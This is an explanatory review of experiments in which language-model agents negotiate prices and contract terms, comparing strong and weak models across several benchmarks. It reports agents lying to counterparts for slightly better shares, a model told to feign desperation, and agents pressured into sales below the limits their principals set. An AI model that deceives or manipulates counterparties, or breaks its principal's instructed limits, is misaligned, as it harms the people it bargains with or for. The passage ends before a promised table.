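# Do More Capable Language Models Win Better Terms? Experiments in Negotiation and Contract Drafting

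## How a negotiation between unequal agents is set up and scored

Automated negotiation is the use of software to settle prices and other terms on somebody's behalf. For decades, the software mostly exchanged numbers. Since about 2023, researchers have been using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some firms now use them for real purchases. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses such software for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. The models on the market differ a good deal in ability, so a buyer whose model is weaker than the seller's may pay more or sign a contract with terms the buyer later regrets.

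An *agent* here is a language model that has a role, a goal and some private information, and bargains without a person controlling each step. The *principal* is the person or firm it bargains for. A *capability gap* is a difference in general ability between the two sides' models.

### Turning a language model into a bargaining agent

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical set-up. Each agent starts from a written prompt giving its role, a description of the item, the worst price it may accept, the formula for its payoff, and some tactical advice, such as to open far from its limit and concede slowly. (Opening offers tend to pull the final price towards themselves, an effect known as *anchoring*.) The agent then uses a short set of commands to make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message,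 look up past market prices, wait, or quit. The seller posts a price, the buyer answers, and the two alternate for at most ten rounds. Before each move, an agent writes out reasoning that the other side never sees. Neither side knows the other's limit, or whether any price would suit them both.

The commands make it possible to score a negotiation, because they identify which statements are offers. In free conversation, "these usually go for about 50" could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues made only the offer command binding and left the chat for persuasion. Liang and Xu allowed messages alongside formal offers and used another language model to extract the final terms from the conversation. When they checked its output, they found four contracts in which an agent had entered the price per unit as the total payment. Left uncorrected, each would have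 looked like a ruinous sale, though four errors in nearly ten thousand negotiations hardly matter.

A deal usually closes when one agent accepts the other's latest offer, and if the rounds run out first, both get nothing. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the buyer and seller instead name their prices at the same time, and the deal closes automatically at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's ask. An agent under that rule can still bid too much, but it never has to decide whether to accept an offer, a decision some weak models get wrong.

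A score depends on both the model and its prompt. Bergemann and colleagues coach their agents in tactics, whereas *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent its limit and lets it choose its own tactics. A model may therefore bargain better in one study than in another because it had better instructions.

### One sale, and why its price misleads

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) ran a simple sale in NegotiationArena, an earlier test environment for bargaining models. The seller will take no less than 40 and the buyer will pay no more than 60. These limits are their *reservation prices*, and the prices between them form the *bargaining range*, also called the zone of possible agreement. The *surplus*, the total gain from a deal, is the difference between the limits, here 20.

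Suppose they settle at 55. The seller gains 15, because it would have accepted 40. The buyer gains 5, because it would have paid 60. Each side's *surplus share* is its gain divided by the surplus:

- seller's share = (price − seller's limit) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit) = 15 ÷ 20 = 75 percent
- buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's limit) = 5 ÷ 20 = 25 percent

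Any other price in the range would have produced the same surplus of 20 and divided it differently.

If the buyer had talked the seller down from 55 to 50, the price would have fallen by 9 percent and the buyer's gain would have risen by 100 percent. The gap between those two percentages grows as the range between the buyer's and seller's limits narrows relative to the price. In a sale from *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller's limit is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000. Moving the price by $5,000 changes it by only about 2 percent, but $5,000 is half of the amount the two sides are bargaining over. So if a study finds that strong agents get prices 2 percent better, the reader needs the limits to tell whether the advantage is trivial or very large.

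Surplus share ignores the size of the surplus, so three quarters of a two-dollar surplus scores the same as three quarters of a two-thousand-dollar one. Calculating it also requires knowing both parties' limits. Experimenters know them because they set them, but nobody knows both in a real market, so field studies usually have to use prices instead.

### Bargaining over several issues

When two sides negotiate only a price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most commercial contracts also cover terms such as delivery dates, quantities and warranties, so the total gain is no longer fixed. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) built *PieArena* from exercises used in business-school negotiation courses. One exercise is a job offer that covers salary, bonus, start date, location and benefits. Suppose a later start is worth $8,000 to the candidate and costs the employer $2,000. If the candidate gets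 the later start and takes $5,000 less in salary, both come out $3,000 ahead. Zhu and colleagues therefore score both the *total pie*, which is the two sides' combined gain over walking away, and each side's *pie share*.

Another of their exercises is a licence for an invention that may or may not win regulatory approval. The inventor is more optimistic about approval than the firm. In an example with invented numbers, the firm agrees to pay a bonus of 100 only if the invention is approved. The inventor puts the chance of approval at 60 percent and so values the bonus at 60, while the firm puts it at 20 percent and expects the bonus to cost 20. If the bonus replaces 40 of the upfront payment, each side expects to be 20 better off. But they cannot both be right about the chance of approval, so part of the apparent gain is a bet. A side that understood the odds better could win such bets regularly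 while the score recorded a gain for both.

*PieArena* also includes a case in which no deal is acceptable to both sides. A buyer wants a site free of restrictions, and the seller will sell only if the site's present use continues. Their price limits overlap, so an agent that looks only at price will keep haggling. The right choice is to walk away, and Zhu and colleagues admitted a model to their main tests only if it did so every time.

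### Deal rate

An agent that bargains hard may lose the deal. The *deal rate* is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. If an agent's payoff is zero when there is no agreement, its average payoff is its deal rate multiplied by its average gain per deal. In the sale above, a seller that insists on 55 and reaches a deal 60 percent of the time earns 9 on average (0.6 × 15), while one that settles for 51 and reaches a deal 95 percent of the time earns about 10.5 (0.95 × 11).

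Zhang and colleagues found a mild case of this among recent models. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 72.1 percent of the surplus in the deals it made, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took 69.9 percent. But GLM-5.1 closed 95.1 percent of the feasible deals and Claude closed 99.3 percent, so GLM-5.1 ended with slightly less of the surplus overall, 68.6 percent against 69.4. The margins of error overlap, so the two models are best treated as tied, which the per-deal figure alone would not have shown.

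However, tough bargaining doesn't always lead to fewer deals. In experiments by Bergemann and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus among five models and had the highest deal rate, both as buyer and as seller. As a seller, it opened with a very high price and then conceded enough to close.

A high deal rate is not always good either. For a third of the items in the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, the most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept. No price could suit both, so any agreement was a mistake by at least one side. If the deal rate pools these cases with ordinary ones, agents score higher for accepting deals they should refuse.

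All of these scores mix the skill of the agent under test with that of its opponent. A seller that takes 75 percent may be strong or may have met a weak buyer. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to the usual design, in which one language model bargains with another.

### What stands in for capability

Studies measure general ability only by proxy, using the model's size (its number of parameters), product tier, release date, or rank on general benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The effect of any of these is hard to separate from the effect of how the provider trained the model to behave.

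After a model's initial training on text, its provider trains it further, often on human ratings of its answers, and raters tend to like agreeable answers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes this as one reason why agents concede early, since a model that has learned to be accommodating may give ground too soon however well it reasons. This hypothesis cannot be a full explanation if it means that all providers' training pushes models the same way. Liang and Xu found that when each model bargained with a copy of itself, Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the buyer, OpenAI's leaned towards the seller, and Google's split the surplus about evenly. Providers may instil different amounts of agreeableness, or different habits altogether.

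Model size is an easy proxy for capability to compare, but it doesn't capture differences in training. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that further training made small models more selective about what they conceded. They held good positions, turned down bad proposals and gave way on points worth little to them. This improvement came from practice with rewards, while imitation of example dialogues alone made over-conceding more common in one test. Bergemann and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in two small Qwen models, where imitation roughly doubled the surplus share and lowered the deal rate, and practice with rewards then partly undid both changes. When a large model beats a small one, some of its lead may therefore come from training rather than size.

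Product tiers differ in several ways at once. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the cheapest tier from each provider was also the previous generation, and two of those three models could not reason at length before answering. A flagship's win over one of the three could therefore come from scale, newer training or extra reasoning. Across providers, the tier sometimes failed to predict the winner. Qwen's flagship, for example, was the weakest seller when it met the other two flagships. Liang and Xu point out that isolating the effect of training style would require varying it while holding underlying ability fixed, which they did not have the means to do.

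Neither release date nor benchmark rank reliably predicts how well a model negotiates. GPT-5.2 ranks below the older GPT-5 in *PieArena*, and Claude Opus 4.7 scores below Opus 4.6 in *TERMS-Bench*. A single update can easily make a model better at mathematics and more eager to please. Ríos and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score close together on general tests but bargain very differently.

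Bargaining may not be a single skill that these proxies could track. In *PieArena*, Claude Opus 4.5 without added planning software ranked first of thirteen models in negotiations over several issues, though the leaders were close, and eleventh in negotiations over price alone.

### Better prices, induced losses and exploitable clauses

When people say a strong agent "exploits" a weak one, they can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

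The mildest is a *better price*. If the buyer in the sale above pays 55 instead of 50, it does worse but still gains 5, and it is right to accept.

An *induced loss* occurs when one agent gets the other to accept a *loss-making deal*, one that leaves it worse off than no deal, as a price of 62 would leave the buyer. Economists call accepting such a deal individually irrational. Bergemann and colleagues observed induced losses most clearly where no price was acceptable to both sides. How often they occurred in those cases clearly depended on the opponent. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit 11.5 percent of the time, while o3 as the seller never did. Averaged over all opponents, the rate was 5 percent for o3 as the buyer and 0.4 percent for the buyer with the next-highest rate.

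Weak agents also lose money against equally weak opponents. When Liang and Xu had each model bargain with a copy of itself, which researchers call *self-play*, the cheapest tier accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, although the prompt prohibited them. The middle tier did so in 0.6 percent, and the flagships never did. Most of the errors were buyers overestimating their revenue. Researchers therefore need to know how often a weak agent loses money against an equal before they attribute its losses to a strong opponent. Average surplus shares don't show this, because Liang and Xu, like Bergemann and colleagues, exclude loss-making deals from them.

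An *exploitable clause* is a term that the other side accepts without foreseeing the advantage it gives its author or adjusting the price to reflect it. The harm comes after signing, so this kind of exploitation requires a contract that governs later events. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term supply contract. The contract fixes quantity and price, but nobody can list every impurity that coal might contain. Years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, and the contract does not rule it out. This is an *incomplete contract*, meaning that it does not settle what happens in every situation that may arise, and whoever controls the mine decides what it left open.

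In an invented example, clean coal is worth 60 a tonne to the plant and costs the mine 40, and they agree on a price of 50. High-ash coal is worth only 45 to the plant and costs the mine 35. The plant must take what the mine delivers and has no other supplier nearby.

| Per tonne | Plant's gain | Mine's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean coal at 50, as both expected | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| High-ash coal at 50 | −5 | 15 | 10 |
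| Clean coal again, after the plant agrees to pay 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The last row shows what economists call *hold-up*. The mine offers to return to clean coal for a surcharge of 10, and the plant accepts because breaking even is better than losing 5. A score taken at signing would have shown an even split, but the mine ended up with all the gains.

A *contingency clause* fixes in advance what the parties must do if a stated event occurs. "If ash exceeds 10 percent, the price falls by 15" would have protected the plant, because the mine would then have gained nothing from delivering high-ash coal. The mine's agent might instead propose that "the mine may supply other grades when its usual seam is unavailable", with the mine deciding when the seam is unavailable. This clause looks routine but gives the mine the same power as the gap did. It is exploitable if the plant's agent misses this,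 but an ordinary concession if the agent notices and asks for a lower price in return.

Hart's theory assumes that the plant's owners foresee that the mine could exploit their dependence on it, so they may build at an equal distance from several mines or buy this one outright. Each side's share of the surplus at signing cannot show whether a weaker language model would have the same foresight. An experiment would have to hold both sides to the contract after signing, let the event occur, and check whether the disadvantaged side had received anything in return for the risk.

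## Tournaments in which every model bargains with every other

In a round-robin tournament, every model bargains with every other, usually in both roles. Because all the models face the same opponents, a high score is less likely to reflect only a weak opponent. Researchers can also see whether the same models win against every opponent, as they should if general ability decides the outcome.

### NegotiationArena

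Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, built NegotiationArena and entered OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. Each ordered pair of models played each of three games 60 times.

- In the *sale*, with the limits of 40 and 60 described above, the seller names the first price.
- In the *ultimatum game*, one player holds $100 and proposes a split. The other can accept it or make a counteroffer, and if they never agree, both get nothing.
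- In the *exchange game*, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with the reverse. Each tries to end with as many units as possible, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall. As a buyer, it paid 41 on average and kept 95 percent of the surplus, but all four models got similar prices as sellers. Some of GPT-4's low purchase prices may have required little skill, because GPT-3.5 misread its instructions in a fifth of its sale games and tried to sell for exactly 40, its own cost.

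A player's position often mattered more than its model. In the exchange game between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, GPT-4 won 76 percent of the decided games when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72 percent when it moved second. In the ultimatum game, the player who started with the money almost always kept the larger share, unless that player was GPT-3.5.

Weak opponents sometimes caused strong models to play badly. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered an even split and GPT-3.5 replied with a transfer that was impossible under the rules. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice, but then lost track of its own interests and ended up offering most of its money. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024), which tested six models of the same period, also reports that the most powerful models sometimes lost to weaker ones.

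Bianchi and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 bargain with each other and told one to beg and pretend to be desperate, which raised its payoff by as much as 20 percent. Both sides used the same model, so one line in a prompt had produced the kind of gap that readers of tournament results would attribute to ability.

### The same games with newer models

Ríos and colleagues reran all three games in late 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They kept the original prompts. In the sale, each model played 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself.

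Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the second-highest earnings as a seller but did poorly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly as both. Claude's result is hard to explain by general ability, since the same model played both roles.

In the ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83.35 of the $100 when it made the proposals to GPT-4.1 mini. The proposer's position is very strong, because if the game runs to its last turn, the proposer makes the final offer, and a purely self-interested opponent would take a few dollars over nothing. But other proposers earned noticeably less from the same position, which is better evidence of an effect of the model than the high share alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did consistently better than the other models when it moved first in the exchange game, a position that had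 tended to lose in 2024.

In 2024, most pairs in the sale settled below the midpoint of 50, so buyers did better. Ríos and colleagues later had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each bargain with a copy of itself while they widened the bargaining range from 10 to 90. Sellers took more in narrow ranges and buyers took more in wide ones, with the switch at a range of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini. One likely reason is that a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit can't raise its opening price to match it, so the buyer keeps whatever lies above that price. In the standard range of 20, sellers did better with these two models under rules that had favoured buyers two years earlier, so the advantage of a role depends on the models as well as the rules.

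Twenty games per cell is a small sample, and every game in the main comparison used the same two limits. The results are enough to distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from GPT-4.1 mini, but not to rank the models between them.

### Fifteen thousand sales

The tournament by Bergemann and colleagues is much larger, with five models from 2025: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for 25 pairings. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, for 15,000 negotiations in total. For 400 of the listings, there was a price acceptable to both buyer and seller.

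The table gives the buyer's average share of the surplus, in percent, for deals that left neither side worse off.

| Buyer | from o3 | from Gemini 2.5 Pro | from GPT-4.1 | from Gemini 2.5 Flash | from DeepSeek-V3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32.3 | 33.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 61.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.8 | 36.6 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 37.3 | 48.5 | 35.1 |
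| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 23.4 | 38.9 | 41.2 | 47.1 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 16.8 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 36.5 | 24.3 |
| *Seller's average share* | *77.0* | *72.6* | *57.7* | *57.6* | *49.6* | |

The buyer's share of the surplus ranged from 11.6 percent, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3, to 61.8 percent, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3. If a seller would accept $900 for a used laptop and the buyer would pay up to $1,200, the surplus is $300. At those shares, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pay about $1,165 and o3 about $1,015.

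That 50-point gap comes from changing both the buyer and the seller. With the same seller, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with o3 as the buyer adds 17 to 29 points. But o3 gains about 30 points by moving from buyer to seller, so the role mattered about as much as the model.

Averaging each pair's results over both roles removes most of that effect. o3 takes 68 percent of the surplus from GPT-4.1 and about 70 percent from DeepSeek-V3 and from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 52 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes 63 to 67 percent from each of the other three models. Among those three, GPT-4.1 is slightly ahead and the other two are level. The five models therefore fall into two groups, with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro well ahead of the rest.

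Where a deal was possible, o3 closed 98.0 percent of negotiations as a buyer and 95.6 percent as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the worst prices as a buyer and closed the fewest deals, 86.4 percent. With failed negotiations counted as zero, o3 captured 46.3 percent of the available surplus as a buyer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 21.0 percent.

Gemini 2.5 Flash won its smallest share of the surplus when it had the least room to bargain. It kept about 17 percent in the fifth of cases where the buyer's limit was lowest and 30 percent in the fifth where it was highest, while o3 kept between 44 and 50 percent throughout. Bergemann and colleagues treat this consistency as a sign of strategic competence. However, DeepSeek-V3's share as a buyer varied about as little as o3's, so a consistent share does not by itself show that a model bargains well.

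### How the best sellers won

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than the others. Bergemann and colleagues measure concessions as the fraction of its remaining margin over cost that a seller gives up in each round. This fraction was 0.55 for o3, 0.52 for GPT-4.1 and 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The next table applies those averages to an item that costs the seller 100. It is only an illustration, since real concessions vary from round to round.

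| Seller | Opening price | After one concession | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 304 | 192 | 141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 206 | 160 | 134 |
| GPT-4.1 | 207 | 151 | 125 |

o3 takes 112 off its price in its first concession, twice as much as GPT-4.1 does. The buyer sees the price falling quickly, which is a reason to keep talking. o3 can offer such a large discount because it starts so high, and even afterward it is asking 41 more than GPT-4.1.

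Starting high also lets the seller find out how much each buyer will pay and charge more to those who give in early, which economists call *price discrimination*. o3 took 88.4 percent of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7 percent from a copy of itself. A seller who opens at a modest price loses the chance to charge less resistant buyers more.

The buyers could have checked o3's opening prices by looking up an item's past high and low prices. For Craigslist items, Bergemann and colleagues set the high at the posted price and the low at half of it. The seller's cost was, on average, about three quarters of the low, so an opening price of three times the cost would usually be above the posted price.

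Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well without such an opening. As a seller, it started at almost the same multiple of cost as GPT-4.1 but took 72.6 percent of the surplus, compared with 57.7 percent for GPT-4.1. It conceded more slowly and negotiated for about one round longer. It lost some deals this way, closing 91.7 percent as a seller compared with GPT-4.1's 95.2 percent, but its larger shares more than made up for them.

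Buyers' first counteroffers were between 34 and 40 percent below the asking price. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest buyer, started in the middle of that range at 37 percent but then conceded too quickly. In each round it gave up 67 percent of its remaining gain, compared with 47 percent for o3. At those rates, if a buyer's limit is 100 and its last bid was 60, Gemini 2.5 Flash would next bid about 87 and o3 about 79.

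### Is it the opening price?

These patterns fit anchoring, which Bianchi and colleagues tested directly in their NegotiationArena experiments. They had GPT-4 bargain with itself 100 times with randomly drawn limits. The rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.716, where 1 would mean that a higher opening always went with a higher final price. When Ríos and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

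The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A seller with a higher cost will tend to open higher and settle higher, even if the opening itself has no influence. Ríos and colleagues adjusted for this by expressing each price as the share of the surplus it would give the seller. But this creates a new link between the two numbers, because both now depend on the seller's cost. Suppose every seller opens at 50 and every deal closes at 45, so the opening price can't explain anything. When the seller's cost rises from 20 to 40, both shares fall, and across many games the two would be almost perfectly correlated.

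The example is close to what happened. Opening prices in these games clustered at round numbers, especially 50, across a wide range of costs. The buyers' limits were between 60 and 80, so a seller who opened at 50 gave up at least 10 before the bargaining began.

Varying who makes the first offer is more informative. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer opened. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied deals over several issues and told some agents what the other side valued. Those agents used the information early and accurately in their reasoning, but it did not reliably get them better terms. The final agreements mostly followed the opening offers.

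If opening offers matter this much, part of a strong agent's advantage may be easy to copy. A principal with a weaker model could instruct it to ask for three times cost, although the model would still need the ability to understand the other side and manage the concessions that follow.

It is less clear whether stronger models resist anchoring better. The correlations come from models playing against themselves, so they don't measure how unequal pairs bargain. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 32.3 and 28.8 percent of the surplus when they bought from o3, while the other three buyers kept between 11.6 and 22.5 percent. Even the two best buyers gave up more than two thirds of the surplus.

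### Losses where no deal was possible

For the other 200 listings, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so both should have walked away. Most did, and the exceptions were mainly sellers facing o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5 percent of these negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.5 percent.

GPT-4.1 made bad sales in 11.5 percent of its negotiations with o3, or 23 of 200. Its average over all five buyers was 2.3 percent, or 23 of 1,000, so it made none to the other four buyers, which included a copy of itself. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also made bad sales only to o3. This is strong evidence that o3 induced the losses, particularly since the prompt required each agent to calculate its payoff before accepting an offer.

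The losses did not follow bargaining strength, however. DeepSeek-V3 was the worst seller by surplus share but made only one bad sale to o3, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the second-best seller, made seven. So a model can give up a lot of surplus and still stay within its limit. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the bad sales to pressure from o3's aggressive bargaining. This is plausible, but they did not vary o3's tactics to see which ones worked.

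### From a ranking to an effect of capability

o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second in both roles, which is what one would expect if a general ability were at work. The other three models did not keep their order. DeepSeek-V3 was third as a buyer and last as a seller, and GPT-4.1 was fourth as a buyer and third as a seller.

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not measure the effect of capability. The 15,000 negotiations show precisely how these five models do against each other, but the sample for testing whether capability produces better terms is only five models. If an independent test of general ability also ranked o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the top two, the match could be chance, since two random orderings of five models would have the same top pair one time in ten.

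The match between the two Gemini models is the closest to a controlled comparison, because they share a provider and a generation. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 67 percent of the surplus when bargaining with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a large advantage for the higher tier, but it is only one pair. Liang and Xu, who used three tiers from each of three providers, conclude that capability governs how much value agents create, which is separate from who gets it.

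Another difficulty is that Bergemann and colleagues coached every agent in tactics through the prompt, so the tournament partly tests how well a model carries out somebody else's plan. That clearly takes some skill, since all five models got the same advice and only o3 opened at three times cost. But a model that would have found these tactics unaided gained no advantage from that ability, and the ranking might be different without the coaching.

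*PieArena* shows how much outside help can change a ranking. Zhu and colleagues had each of thirteen models meet every other six times in each role, in three exercises. They then estimated a skill score for each model from all the results at once:

- expected share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill + effect of speaking first + effect of the role in that exercise)

The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If two models have equal skill and neither has any other advantage, the expected share for each is half of the pie. A one-point lead in skill would raise the stronger model's expected share to 73 percent. The method estimates the effects of speaking order and role separately, so that a model isn't credited for a favourable position.

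In the exercises with several issues, the best models were too close to rank. Zhu and colleagues gave every model software that tracked the negotiation, inferred the other side's preferences, and set a goal for each round. The weaker models gained most. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh and xAI's Grok 3 mini from eleventh to eighth, while the leaders improved only a little. In the exercise about price alone, OpenAI's GPT-5 won clearly without the software, but its lead shrank when every model had it.

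Zhu and colleagues also selected the thirteen models from 326 candidates, screening out those that failed the walk-away test or could not finish a negotiation properly. The remaining models are closer in ability than the models a firm might use, so the tournament probably understates how much a very weak agent would lose.

The scores depend partly on things other than ability in the usual sense. Gemini 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok 3 got mid-table results although they calculated correctly only 12 and 15 percent of the time. Models that lied more than their opponents, as judged by another language model, tended to get a slightly larger share, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. However, xAI's Grok 4 was competitive despite having one of the lower lie rates.

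None of these games could reveal an exploitable clause, because all of them end at signing, including the licence exercise in *PieArena*.

The training experiments by Bergemann and colleagues show that a model can become a better bargainer without becoming larger. When their smaller Qwen model, with 8 billion parameters, bought from GPT-4.1, it kept 22 percent of the surplus before training and 41 percent after being trained to imitate a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1 kept 39 percent when it bought the same items from the same opponent, but it closed deals in 95 percent of negotiations, compared with 86 percent for the trained Qwen model.

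Practice with rewards then brought the small model back down to 20 percent. The model received no reward for walking away or signing a loss-making deal, but some reward for almost any other deal, so it learned to close deals. For the larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, imitation raised its share as a seller from 39 to 58 percent but cut its deal rate from 97 to 49 percent, so it earned less overall.

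Training with rewards doesn't always make a model concede easily. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer that learned through practice to open with very low offers and concede in small steps. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 and paid $30 for an item that had cost the seller about $23, keeping about four fifths of the surplus.

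## Strong and weak agents haggling over consumer goods

The five models in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues were all fairly capable, so the results are little evidence of how people fare when their agent is far weaker than the other side's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, the study most often cited on that question, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a wider range of models, nine in all, buy and sell cars, electronics and houses. They concluded that people with weaker agents lose money. (They are not the Zhu and colleagues who built *PieArena*.) Anthropic cites the study in Project Deal, its own trial with real goods.

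The full paper dates from June 2025, and a retitled version followed in September. Nothing published since then has given new numbers. Zhu and colleagues' November workshop version is a one-page abstract with no numbers, and their lab's page for *The Automated but Risky Game* adds none.

### Five budgets and a language model as referee

Zhu and colleagues collected 100 products with real retail prices and used 50 of them in the main experiment. Both agents received the retail price, but only the seller received the wholesale cost and only the buyer received its budget. The buyer spoke first, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself.

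Each pairing bargained over every product five times, with a different budget each time. The last column applies the rules to a product with a retail price of 100 and a cost of 80.

| Budget | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.2 × retail price | 120 |
| Retail | retail price | 100 |
| Mid | halfway between retail price and cost | 90 |
| Wholesale | cost | 80 |
| Low | 0.8 × cost | 64 |

At the low budget, any deal breaks at least one side's limit. At the wholesale budget, the only acceptable price leaves the seller with no profit. A seller can therefore make a legitimate profit in at most three out of five negotiations, and a high deal rate may mean that agents are breaking their limits.

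Companies rarely publish their wholesale costs, so Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o estimate them. The paper prints only one product in full, a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The cost is exactly 80 percent of the price, which looks more like a rule of thumb than market data. All the profit results depend on such estimates.

GPT-4o also acted as referee. After each round, it extracted the seller's latest price and judged whether the buyer had accepted the offer, rejected it or wanted to continue. If it mistook a polite reply for an acceptance, that would count as a deal. It was also instructed to ignore extras, so a car at $22,900 counted the same with or without a $3,000 warranty.

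The main score is the *price reduction rate*, which is simply the discount from the retail price:

- price reduction rate = (retail price − final price) ÷ retail price

If the Camry sells for $25,000, the rate is 7.4 percent. Buyers want a high rate and sellers a low one. The rate covers only completed deals.

### Why the seller's model mattered more

By this score, o3 was the best negotiator overall, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were close behind, and GPT-3.5 was the worst. But o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 earned the most as sellers, with total profits about 13 and 12 times those of GPT-3.5. GPT-4o-mini made the highest average profit per deal, about 26 percent over cost, but sold in only about 37 percent of its negotiations, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's commentary on the study, *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*.

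The choice of seller changed the price much more than the choice of buyer did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points between sellers.

Some of this asymmetry probably comes from the rules. The referee took prices only from the seller's messages, and a deal closed only when the buyer accepted, so a seller that refused to lower its price left the buyer to accept it or go without a deal. The seller also knew the cost, while the buyer had to guess how far the price could fall. In the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, where either side could make a binding offer and neither knew the other's limit, which agent played the buyer mattered nearly as much as which played the seller.

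Being the seller can itself be an advantage, apart from whether the buyer's or the seller's model matters more. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang and colleagues found that twelve of thirteen models captured more of the surplus as sellers than as buyers, though none of them closed more deals in that role.

### Larger models from the same family

The study's best evidence that capability affects outcomes comes from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Zhu and colleagues had six of them, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, bargain with each other and with DeepSeek-R1. In both sets of matches, larger models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. The six models share a provider and a generation, so differences in training style are a less likely explanation.

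To compare models across providers, Zhu and colleagues combined discounts and profit into one negotiation score. The score had a correlation of 0.93 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 0.80 with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Its correlation with model size was only 0.53, partly because GPT-3.5 is large but old and the researchers had to estimate the size of some commercial models.

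These correlations seem to conflict with *PieArena* and *TERMS-Bench*, in which newer or higher-ranked models sometimes bargained worse. The likely reason is that the models here range from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, a gap in ability so large that almost any test would put those two in the same order. Recent flagships are close enough in general ability for training and habits to outweigh the differences.

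Liang and Xu conclude that buying a more capable model does not necessarily get the buyer better terms. When they doubled the retail price in their supply-chain game, which enlarged the surplus, GPT-5-mini and especially GPT-4o-mini shifted towards deals that favoured the buyer. The flagship GPT-5.2 divided the gains much as before and left more to the seller.

### What a weak agent cost its principal

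To measure how a mismatch in capability affects the price, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B as the weak ones. In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. They replaced first the buyer and then the seller with a weak model, and compared what the buyer paid.

The last two columns show the change in payment from the baseline, first as printed in the paper and then as recomputed from the average payments.

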